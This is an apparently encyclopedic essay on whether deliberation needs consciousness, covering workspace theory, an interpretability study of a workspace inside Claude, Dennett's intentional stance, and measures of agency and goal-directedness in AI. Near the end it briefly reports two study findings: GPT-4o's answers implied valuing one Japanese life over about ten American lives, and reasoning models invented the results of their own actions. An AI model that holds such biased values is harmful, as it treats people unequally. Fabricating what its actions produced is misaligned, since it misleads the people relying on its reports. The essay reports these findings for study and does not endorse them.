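The prediction assumes that the brain has no other way to pass results around. If a smaller hub connected memory, planning and evaluation but not speech, people could deliberate without being able to report it. Defenders of the theory can reply that almost any fact might bear on a decision, so a hub for deliberation would have to connect to nearly everything. This is a good reason to expect a workspace, but a weaker reason to expect that speech always has access to it.

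Even if the theory is right, only the results are conscious. The woman is conscious of the two lengths and of the verdict that the car won't fit, but the process that compares the lengths runs outside the workspace. Conscious deliberation would then be a series of conscious results with unconscious processing between them.

The philosopher Neil Levy used the theory in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) to explain when an action expresses the agent's own values. He argues that only information the agent is conscious of, in the access sense, gets checked against the full range of her attitudes. One of his cases is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who in 1987, apparently while sleepwalking, drove to his in-laws' home and attacked them, killing his mother-in-law. A jury acquitted him. Parks must have responded to a lot of information to drive there. But on Levy's account, the information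 that he was attacking his mother-in-law was never checked against his affection for her or his moral beliefs, which would have stopped him.

Conscious attitudes can also fail to integrate with the rest of a person's attitudes and behaviour, as when a doctor smokes. This doesn't refute Levy, who claims only that consciousness is necessary for full integration. Nomy Arpaly's example of Huckleberry Finn is harder for him to explain. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong. She thinks Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, a good moral reason that he doesn't recognise as one. Levy can answer that Huck is well aware of Jim's hopes and kindness, and fails only to realise that they matter morally. If so, an agent needs access to the considerations but doesn't have to recognise them as reasons.

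### Thoughts and reasons that depend on experience

In 1990 the philosopher John Searle argued for what he called the **connection principle**: an unconscious state is a genuine thought only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People think of things under particular aspects. Someone who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same thing.
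2. Facts about behaviour and neurons don't settle which aspect a thought has.
3. While a thought is unconscious, nothing is there except neurons.
4. So an unconscious thought can have its aspect only because the neurons could produce a conscious thought with that aspect.

Searle concluded that the unconscious inferences psychologists use to explain visual illusions don't exist. He compared them with the "aim" of a plant that turns towards the light only because a hormone makes it grow that way. If he is right, the process reading of "ratiomorphic" is false wherever the supposed premises could never become conscious. But his principle allows any amount of unconscious deliberation, as long as each thought in it *could* become conscious.

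Critics can attack step 2 by pointing out that someone who wants water but has never heard of H₂O will reach for the bottle labelled "water" and ignore the one labelled "H₂O". Searle thought that such behaviour always fits more than one interpretation. Step 4 seems to be a bigger problem for him. If a thought has its aspect because of what certain neurons could produce, then a fact about neurons settles the aspect, which step 2 denies.

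Declan Smithies, who rejected the taking condition on inference, argues in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019) that all justification for belief ultimately depends on phenomenal consciousness. His argument draws on blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can guess what is there much better than chance. A hypothetical patient might guess so well and so readily that he could use his guesses as freely as a sighted person uses sight. Smithies thinks that seeing a cross on the left justifies believing that there is one, but that this patient's hunch alone doesn't. The patient could check his hunches and find that they are usually right, but then his justification would come from their record.

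Philosophers who think reliability is what justifies a belief will say that the hunch is justified anyway. Trusting such a hunch does seem rash, but this may be because the patient doesn't know where it comes from, rather than because he lacks an experience.

Smithies's view also has limited bearing on deliberation. The gambler who bets on red after a run of blacks has no justification for his belief that red is due, yet he can deliberate about how much to bet. If Smithies is right, an agent without experience could never have justified beliefs to deliberate from, but it might still deliberate.

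### Arguments that deliberation can do without consciousness

In 2008 the philosopher David Rosenthal argued that consciousness adds little to the function of thought. In his view, a thought is conscious when the person has a further thought that she is thinking it. Suppose a woman concludes that a car won't fit in her garage because she believes the garage is four metres long. Her conclusion depends on what she believes about the garage, and a further thought about her own mind doesn't change what follows about the car. Rosenthal explains experience in the same way, so his argument applies to phenomenal consciousness too.

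Workspace theorists will reject Rosenthal's starting point, because they think that becoming conscious changes which processes can use a thought. Someone who accepts it can still reply that people sometimes deliberate about their own judgements. A surveyor who wonders whether he is too tired to trust his estimate has to think about the estimate as his own, and by Rosenthal's definition that would normally make it conscious. This kind of deliberation may therefore require consciousness even on Rosenthal's theory, but wondering only about the length of the car does not.

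Peter Carruthers accepts workspace theory but argues that judgements and decisions are never conscious. He thinks only sensory contents, such as sights, mental images and the words people say silently to themselves, can enter the workspace. When someone considering a job offer thinks, "I'll take it," she may seem to notice herself deciding. Carruthers replies that this sentence isn't a decision, because a real decision settles the matter without further reasoning. The sentence leads her to resign from her old job only because she takes it to express a decision and wants to do what she has decided.

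Keith Frankish defends conscious decisions by treating them as commitments that people are motivated to keep. A signature settles the sale of a house, but only because laws and courts back it. Similarly, the woman's silent sentence may settle what she will do because she already wants to keep her commitments. This seems a fair reply, since any decision depends on some background, such as a memory that preserves it. Carruthers also accepts that conscious images can influence an unconscious decision, as when the woman imagines the new commute or rehearses the arguments in words.

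A more radical argument starts from an imagined agent that works just as a person does but has no conscious experience, like the "zombies" that David Chalmers made famous in 1996. The agent compares two jobs, remembers that one would mean moving its children to a new school, gives this more weight than the salary and turns the job down. It has weighed considerations to settle on an option, which is all the definition of deliberation requires.

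Searle could reply that the agent has no real thoughts and only behaves as if it did. Others deny that imagining such an agent shows it is possible, since someone ignorant of chemistry can imagine water that isn't H₂O. Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras (2022), in *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence*, point to existing machines that beat people at chess, but they assume these machines have no experience, which is part of what is in dispute.

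The imaginary agent has full access to its reasons, so it is not evidence that deliberation is possible without such access. It also doesn't show that people can deliberate without experience. Human deliberation could still depend on experience, just as human circulation depends on a muscular heart even though engineers can build pumps without muscle.

### A test of two theories

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of workspace theory against Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. Its supporters locate consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people who looked at clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5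 seconds.

| | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the brain carries information about the picture | The front as well as the back | The back is enough | Both carried information about the type of picture, but the front carried little about some other features |
| How long activity lasts | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | As long as the picture does | Some areas at the back stayed active, and the second burst was generally missing |
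| Which areas synchronise | Front and back, briefly | Areas within the back, throughout | Some link between front and back, but no lasting link within the back |

Some of each theory's predictions held and others failed. The missing second burst is awkward for workspace theory because people can see that a picture has gone, and that information should have entered the workspace. Its defenders can reply that the viewers had no reason to attend to the disappearance, but the defenders had accepted the prediction beforehand.

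These results count against claims about where and when broadcast happens in the brain, but they don't test whether deliberation needs consciousness. The viewers only had to press a button for certain pictures, and they saw every picture consciously, so there was no unconscious condition for comparison. Flexible reasoning could still depend on broadcast that works differently.

If integrated information theory is right, deliberation requires almost no consciousness. The theory implies that an ordinary digital computer could carry out any computation, including whatever deliberation involves, with almost no experience.

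### Building a workspace from text

By contrast, some machines may be able to meet workspace theory's conditions for consciousness. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2024 that **language agents**, programs that combine a language model with other parts such as a memory, could do so. In a well-known example from 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled a simulated town with 25 characters. The program kept a record in English of what each character had observed. It scored the entries for how recent, important and relevant they were, and added the highest-scoring ones to the language model's prompt. It then added the model's plans and conclusions to the record.

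The entries compete for limited space, and those that get in can influence everything the character does next. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think such agents nearly have a global workspace and would need only fairly small changes to have one. If workspace theory explains experience, the modified agents could be phenomenally conscious. Anyone who finds that incredible can accept the theory as an account of access consciousness and deny that it explains experience.

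### Looking for a workspace inside a language model

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a workspace that nobody had designed. They studied several versions of Anthropic's language model Claude, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model splits text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. For each token it has a long list of numbers, which a series of layers updates in turn. The list from the last layer determines the next token.

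The researchers wanted to know which words a list in a *middle* layer makes the model ready to produce, either immediately or later on. They calculated how a tiny change to the middle list would change the final lists for that token and the ones after it, and averaged the answer over 1,000 passages:

J = average of (change in a final list / change in the middle list)

Mathematicians call a table of such rates a Jacobian. Multiplying a middle list by J and then applying the model's normal last step gives a score for every word. The averaging removes effects specific to one passage and leaves a general readiness to produce the word.

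Each word then corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists. At any moment only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the lists. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the model's internal state the **J-space**. They can also change it directly, for example by swapping the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in a list while leaving the rest alone.

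| Task | Exchange | Output before | Output after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider for ant | 8 | 6 |
| Name the language of a Spanish passage | Spanish for French | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Spanish for French | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish for French | Spanish text | Spanish text |

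The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so the exchange changed an intermediate step in the reasoning. Across 50 questions of this kind, exchanges produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also found the model's representation of the intermediate step without using J, and divided it into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside. Exchanging the inside part changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases, and exchanging the outside part did so in 28 per cent. When they stopped the outside part from affecting the J-space, the 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent.

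The evidence for broadcast is more mixed. If the model uses one shared representation of France, exchanging it for China should change the answers about the country's capital, main language and continent. It did in that example, but across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 exchanges worked, or 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original word was only weakly present in the J-space.

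Removing the most active J-space directions brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero, but the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative. It also did better on arithmetic problems when it could write out the steps, presumably because this left less to hold in the J-space. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the word scores in successively later layers.

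These are chains of reasoning, but they don't involve weighing considerations. In the test closest to a decision, the model read that its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad, and had to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. Swapping the J-space contents for "repeat" and "switch" with each other reversed the choice. But the model had only one consideration, so it had nothing to weigh it against.

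### Is it really a workspace?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that the method builds in its main result. J picks out whatever makes the model ready to produce a word, so one would expect the contents of the J-space to be reportable. He thinks that if the model can report something, it can more or less automatically use it in reasoning.

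One of the experiments suggests otherwise. A model has to track the length of a line to know where to break it. When the researchers changed the count in the J-space from the forties to the sixties, the model still broke the line in the same place. But when they asked it for the number of characters, the same change moved its answer from 46 to 65. A model can therefore use information that isn't in the J-space, and its reasoning might have worked that way too.

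Hoel's other objections are harder to answer. Gurnee and colleagues exclude the last few layers from the workspace because the J-space there mostly contains the next word, and they admit drawing this boundary partly after seeing the data. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers fall into three fairly sharp bands, with the workspace in the middle. Hoel reports an outside analysis of open models that found no such bands, though he warns it wasn't an exact replication.

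Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the outside researchers Anthropic invited to comment, repeated some of the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The model's reports changed in the expected direction, but only weakly, and the tests with arithmetic and rhyme failed, perhaps because the model was less capable or his team had made a mistake. In his two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step. He suspects the questions were too easy, because "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related inside the model that it doesn't need two steps. Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory, but takes no firm position on whether it is like a global workspace.

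In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues distinguish three claims about the model. The weakest is that some of its representations are available for report and flexible reasoning. Butlin and his colleagues consider the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because any direction chosen for its influence on the output is likely to have wide effects inside the model. The strongest is that the model has the workspace Baars described, which connects separate specialised processes. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found such processes.

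Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic, but the first draft of their commentary asked for better evidence of ignition. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment in which they fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the model's internal state followed the proportions smoothly. From about a third of the way through the layers, it jumped to one country or the other. That resembles ignition, but a brain sustains the winning result through feedback loops, which a language model lacks while computing a single token.

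### Why access would leave experience undecided

If later work showed beyond doubt that Claude has a global workspace, Dehaene and Naccache would see no further question about experience, because they hold that being conscious of something just is having it in the workspace. The remaining questions would be how complete the workspace is and whether the system monitors itself. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the J-space involves experience.

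Butlin and his colleagues give a good reason for doubt. Researchers developed workspace theory by comparing conscious and unconscious states in people, and such comparisons can't reveal a condition that both kinds of state share. Similarly, someone who studied the lamps in one house would learn that a lamp lights up when its switch is on, but not that it also needs mains electricity, because every lamp in the house has it. Consciousness might also require living cells, a body to keep alive or a capacity for emotion. Butlin and his colleagues think the findings should modestly raise the probability that language models have experiences, but they remain very uncertain.

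The model's own descriptions don't settle the question either. When the researchers removed the most active J-space directions from some of the middle layers and asked the model to narrate its stream of consciousness, it still wrote fluently, but much more mechanically. The same thing happened when they asked it to describe how a person feels on opening a letter from someone who hasn't written for years. The intervention removes a way of writing about anyone's experience, and it could do this whether or not the model has any of its own. The mechanical narration therefore doesn't show that the researchers removed the source of the model's experience.

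## Attributing goals to artificial agents

People ascribe goals to machines without first deciding whether the machines have experiences. A chess player may say that the computer won't take her knight because it knows it would lose a rook. She explains the computer's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, as she would with a human opponent, and this helps her predict its next moves.

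Dennett's theory of such explanations goes back to *Intentional Systems* (1971). Ten years later, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the **physical stance** works from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. That would be a very slow way to predict when an alarm clock will ring. It is quicker to take the **design stance** and assume that the clock will do what its makers designed it to do, whether it contains a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the **intentional stance** treats the thing as a rational agent:

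1. Work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been able to find out.
2. Work out what it ought to want.
3. Predict that it will do whatever would best get it what it wants if those beliefs were true.

In one of Dennett's examples, a woman on the phone learns that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to buy some wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who could track every particle could make the same prediction, but only after calculating what would happen at every junction on the route. Dennett thinks the Martian would also miss a real pattern, because many different sequences of movements would have led to the same result.

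Dennett argues that if we can reliably predict something's behaviour in many different situations by treating it as a rational agent, it really does have beliefs and desires. A lectern doesn't meet this test. We could "predict" that it will stay put by supposing that it thinks it is at the centre of the world and wants to remain there, but we already knew that it wouldn't move and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

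### The thermostat

Many people think the theory still attributes beliefs far too readily. A thermostat turns off the boiler when the room is warm enough, and we can predict this by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room has reached that temperature. If being predictable in this way is all it takes to have a belief, even very simple devices seem to have beliefs.

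Dennett allows the thermostat about half a dozen belief-like states but denies that they are beliefs about heat, because the same control unit could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train without any internal change. He then imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs it could do without being rebuilt, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of its particular room. On this view, the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though a very large one.

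*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different sights and smells. The explanation "it wants food" covers all these cases, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. A simple thermostat fails the test because the bending of one metal strip explains everything it does. The condition excludes thermostats without requiring anything as demanding as consciousness, but it makes having goals depend partly on how untidy the mechanism is. An animal would seem to lose its desire for food if biologists discovered a single mechanism behind all its foraging.

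Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, addressed the broader complaint that beliefs and desires exist only in the eye of the beholder. He considers a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of 90, that alternates ten black dots with ten white ones. Describing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but stating the rule takes far fewer. If random errors changed nine of the dots, the description would also have to list their positions, at about 10 bits each, but it would still be much shorter than 900 bits. With a quarter of the dots wrong, an efficient code would need about 730 bits. With half of them wrong, the rule would save nothing, and there would be no pattern left.

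Dennett defines a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found that description. He applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of these cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer could then predict the grid's future by repeatedly updating every cell, or by looking for a good chess move. The chess prediction is riskier but takes seconds, and it works because the pattern is real.

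Dennett accepts that two observers might ascribe different beliefs and desires to the same person, disagree about what she will do on some occasions, and still be right equally often in the long run. He thinks there would then be no deeper fact about which of them had found her real beliefs. This is more radical than the point that a diner's choices don't determine her preferences, because the two observers make different predictions.

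### Is it an agent or a device?

The thermostat is a borderline case by the standard of short descriptions, because "heat the room if it is below 20 degrees" is about as short as "keep the room near 20 degrees". Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a calculation. They imagined an observer who watches a triangle move around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. The observer considers two hypotheses:

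- The triangle is an **agent**. It wants to reach one of the balloons, and at each step it usually makes one of the best moves for getting there.
- The triangle is a **device**. It chooses each move by a fixed rule, which depends only on what is in front of it and which way it last moved.

If both hypotheses are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent, given the path) = P(path if agent) / (P(path if agent) + P(path if device))

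The probability of any particular long path is tiny, so it is easier to use its negative natural logarithm. A *lower* number means the hypothesis explains the path better.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
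| Heads for one balloon, then turns back for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, slightly |

For the triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon, the difference is 6.85, so its path is e^6.85, or about 940, times as probable if it is an agent. The slow triangle also counts as an agent, because reaching the blue balloon is difficult enough to be unlikely without some tendency to head for it.

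The results depend on which hypotheses the observer considers. The triangle that turned back counts as an agent only if agents can change goals. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent keeps the same goal throughout, the agent hypothesis scored 92.1, worse than the device hypothesis at 64.5. The randomly moving triangle has a 92 per cent probability of being a device only because the observer must choose between two poor explanations. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall also counted as a device. An onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid walls, but that wasn't one of the four goals.

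Orseau and colleagues also discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which chooses a move from a position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would mostly be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. But the short description is useful only to someone who already knows how to find good Go moves, and leaving that knowledge out of the comparison strongly favours the agent hypothesis.

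### Changing what the actions do

An observer who considers only what a system actually does can mistake luck for purpose. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as one chosen for the job, but it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Giving an expert billiard player heavier balls is a similar test, because it shows whether the player adjusts their shots.

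They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability .9 and on the left with probability .1. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability .75 and slips the other way with probability .25. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

.75 × .9 + .25 × .1 = .70

and if it tries to go left, the chance is .30. Now suppose an experimenter makes the ice so treacherous that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four, and gives it time to learn this. Trying to go right now succeeds with probability .25 × .9 + .75 × .1 = .30, so a mouse that wants the cheese should start trying to go left. A mouse that just has a habit of going right will carry on as before.

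Similar experiments can show what the mouse wants for its own sake. For example, the experimenter can stop the mouse's position from affecting whether the cheese arrives. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

On this definition, an ordinary thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to programs trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to earn more reward. Such a program's rules for choosing actions normally stay fixed after training, so it counts as an agent only together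 with its training process.

That seems right about why the thermostat behaves sensibly, but it makes the goals less clearly the thermostat's own. By the same reasoning, the digger wasp and natural selection together might be an agent that inspects burrows for a reason. Dennett called such reasons free-floating because the wasp needn't have them. The conclusion about trained programs also has exceptions, since a language model can adapt without retraining if someone tells it in the conversation that two of its commands have swapped effects.

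The test also has a practical limitation, because a system can fail to adapt when it doesn't know about the change. If someone secretly reverses a car's steering, the driver will turn the wrong way at first, even though she wants to stay on the road.

### A score for goal-directedness

The tests so far give a verdict on whether something is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a measure of how far its behaviour fits a particular goal. They use another mouse, which starts in the middle of a corridor, sees whether the cheese is to the left or the right, and goes one way or the other. Their method has three steps:

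1. Build a family of models of a mouse that cares about cheese. They range from very reliable to completely random, and each is otherwise as random as possible.
2. Find the model in this family that best predicts what the mouse does.
3. Measure how much better it predicts than a coin toss.

The model mice choose between left and right by the same formula as the diner who chose between salad and cake with random errors, and β again measures how reliable they are. The score is the highest value, over all β, of the average of

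ln P_β(the move the mouse makes) − ln ½

It is in **nats**, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. If the mouse approaches the cheese with probability *a* on either side, the best model does the same, and the score becomes

*a* ln *a* + (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *a*) + ln 2

MacDermott and colleagues give the scores for mice that approach the cheese 100 and 80 per cent of the time. The other scores below follow from their definition.

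| What the mouse does | Where the cheese is | Score (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always approaches the cheese | Left or right at random | 0.69 |
| Approaches it 90% of the time | Left or right at random | 0.37 |
| Approaches it 80% of the time | Left or right at random | 0.19 |
| Approaches it half the time | Left or right at random | 0 |
| Always goes away from it | Left or right at random | 0.69 |
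| Always turns left | Always on the left | 0.69 |
| Always turns left | On the left 90% of the time | 0.37 |
| Always turns left | Left or right at random | 0 |

The score measures evidence in nats. A mouse that approaches the cheese 90 per cent of the time provides about 0.37 nats per choice, or 7.4 nats over 20 independent choices. Its behaviour over those 20 choices is then typically about 1,600 times as probable under the best cheese-seeking model as under random movement.

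A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the top score because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that always avoiding the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always finding it. They add that anyone who dislikes the result can make the score negative for behaviour that does worse than chance.

The mouse that always turns left is a harder case. When the cheese is always on the left, this mouse moves exactly as a perfect cheese-seeker would, so it gets the same score. When the cheese is placed at random, the mouse finds it half the time, and no value of β predicts its moves better than a coin toss. The mouse behaves the same way in both cases, but the measure only compares cheese-seeking with random movement, so it can't identify a habit of turning left. An experimenter who wants to rule out the habit has to move the cheese.

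MacDermott and colleagues warn that a change of circumstances can greatly alter a system's score. The score also depends heavily on what the goal is about. Any completely predictable system gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so it would be pointless to measure how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces. In a test on a larger grid, the researchers enlarged the region that an agent had to reach. Its score for reaching the region fell, because success was easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the region. But the agent always went to the region's nearest squares, and looked very much as if it was aiming for those squares in particular.

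*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead measures how much more likely a system's behaviour is under one method of generating behaviour than under a less goal-directed one. For example, the first method might pick a reward at random and work out how to maximise it, while the second picks actions at random.

### Looking inside, or looking harder at behaviour

If the cheese never moves, nobody can tell the left-turner from the cheese-seeker by their behaviour. Some philosophers think that whether a system has goals depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. Patrick Butlin argued in 2024 that programs that learn by reinforcement meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, because they interact with an environment and learn from the results. He thinks those that also use a model of the environment to search ahead can do something close to acting for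 reasons. AlphaGo's policy network wouldn't meet this further condition by itself, however good its moves are.

Leonard Dung proposed that agency has several dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct influence on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A system can do well on some and badly on others. A thermostat acts directly on the room but doesn't plan, while a program that only gives travel advice may plan a whole month of travel but can't book the tickets. Assessing each dimension separately is often more informative than just deciding whether something is an agent, although it leaves open how much each dimension should count.

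Like Dennett, interpretationists such as Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman start from behaviour, asking which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of what ChatGPT does. If it wants to be helpful, a user can expect it to answer her question, correct itself when she points out a mistake, and try another explanation if she doesn't follow the first. Saying that it wants to predict the next word describes much of its training but gives her very little idea of what it will write. On an interpretationist view, the desire to be helpful could be real even if no part of the network represents it.

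The two sides can agree about a lot of evidence, because an interpretationist also wants to know what a system would do in untested situations, and its inner workings may be the best guide to that. They still disagree about systems that work differently inside but would behave identically in every situation. The standard case is Block's machine, which stores a reply to everything a judge might type. An interpretationist has to either credit it with beliefs or find a reason to treat it as an exception.

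### A plan inside a game-playing network

The best evidence of inner structure so far comes from small networks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban well, although its designers hadn't given it a model of the game or a method for planning. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible.

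The researchers first trained **probes**, which are simple formulas that estimate particular facts from a network's internal activity. Here, the probes estimated facts that a plan would contain, such as which way a box will move when it leaves a given square. This let the researchers watch a plan form inside the network before it acted.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans, and the network's behaviour changed as a result. The plans were therefore more than an observer's summary, since the network was acting on them. The plans also appeared during training at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computing time before moving. The network's planning method resembled a simultaneous search forwards from the current position and backwards from the solution.

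This is strong evidence of planning in one network that plays one game. The network's goal may be harder to locate. It was trained only to put boxes on marked squares, so its planning machinery could have this goal built in without any separate part that represents it. The proposed tests for agency can also give different results for this network. It makes a new plan for each puzzle, but if someone swapped the effects of its "up" and "down" moves, it would probably keep choosing the wrong one.

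### Do language models have preferences?

Language models have no single game to win, so researchers have tried asking them what they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of possible outcomes and asked which they would rather have. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their model, the utility of each outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

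Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. If *x* is one unit better on average and both variances are ½, the model should choose *x* with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent of the time.

Utilities may not fit a model's answers. If it strongly prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, no three utilities can match those preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences were more consistent, and concluded that these models have coherent value systems and don't just parrot their training. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

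Critics doubt that the answers express values at all. In 2025 Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that language models' answers to questions about preferences and values were unstable when the format changed. A forced choice may be especially misleading. If a model has no preference between two lives but must answer "A" or "B", a small influence from the wording may decide which it picks. If that influence is the same every time, the answers will be consistent and will look like a value. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always answers "A" would come out as indifferent. But this doesn't remove an influence from the words "Japanese" and "American" themselves.

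A consistent set of answers is a real pattern by Dennett's definition, because a short list of utilities predicts thousands of choices. But the pattern might be limited to how the model answers a certain kind of question. Coherence can't rule this out, since utilities will fit any choices that are consistent enough. It would be better evidence if the same utilities predicted what a model does during a task, when nobody has asked about its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues also report finding representations of the utilities inside the models. As with the Sokoban probes, the more important test is how the model's decisions change when researchers alter those representations.

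Choosing between listed outcomes also differs from setting a goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a task where they had to choose their own goals. People explored gradually, learned to achieve various goals and differed a lot from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model were very similar. Even Centaur, a model trained on human choices in psychology experiments, didn't behave like the people. Imagining what a person would want to do in a model's place may therefore be a poor way to predict the model's goals.

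### Trying hard and being able

When a model fails at a task, it may lack the ability, or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness so as to separate these. They first test a model on each part of a task and calculate how well it would do if it used all its abilities. Then they give it the whole task:

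goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, even if that wasn't very well, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. Suppose the blocks are 7, 8 and 9 centimetres tall. If the model measures each block once, the 7-centimetre block will look taller than the 8-centimetre one about one time in six. If it averages 16 measurements of each block, this will happen less than once in 10,000 attempts.

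The best tower here is 17 centimetres tall, and a random one is 16 on average. Say that a model's performance on measurement alone implies that it could build towers averaging 16.9 centimetres. If its towers actually average 16.45, its goal-directedness is

(16.45 − 16) / (16.9 − 16) = .5

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed, particularly when they had to gather information. Many could estimate a block's height quite well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was one step in building a tower, often because they stopped measuring too soon. Goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

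These models may lack ability rather than effort, because combining several skills may be an ability in itself. A cook who can chop, fry and make a sauce may still burn the onions when doing all three at once. Everitt and colleagues checked whether the models were just struggling with longer texts, and concluded that this didn't explain the results. But if the models lack any other ability that the separate tests don't measure, that gap will still look like a lack of effort. The models are also old by now, and Everitt and colleagues couldn't properly test the reasoning models of the time, which kept inventing the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore weak evidence about later agents.

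All these tests use a goal that the researchers chose, and a model could pursue it well for the sake of something else. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason for combining tests of behaviour with probes of the model's internal state. The behavioural tests include changes to the environment and tasks with more than one goal, so they could expose a habit like that of the left-turning mouse. The probes could then help show whether the agent represents what it would need to pursue the goal. The combination is promising because the two methods have different weaknesses. A habit can look like the pursuit of a goal in familiar surroundings, and a probe can detect information that plays no part in the agent's choices.

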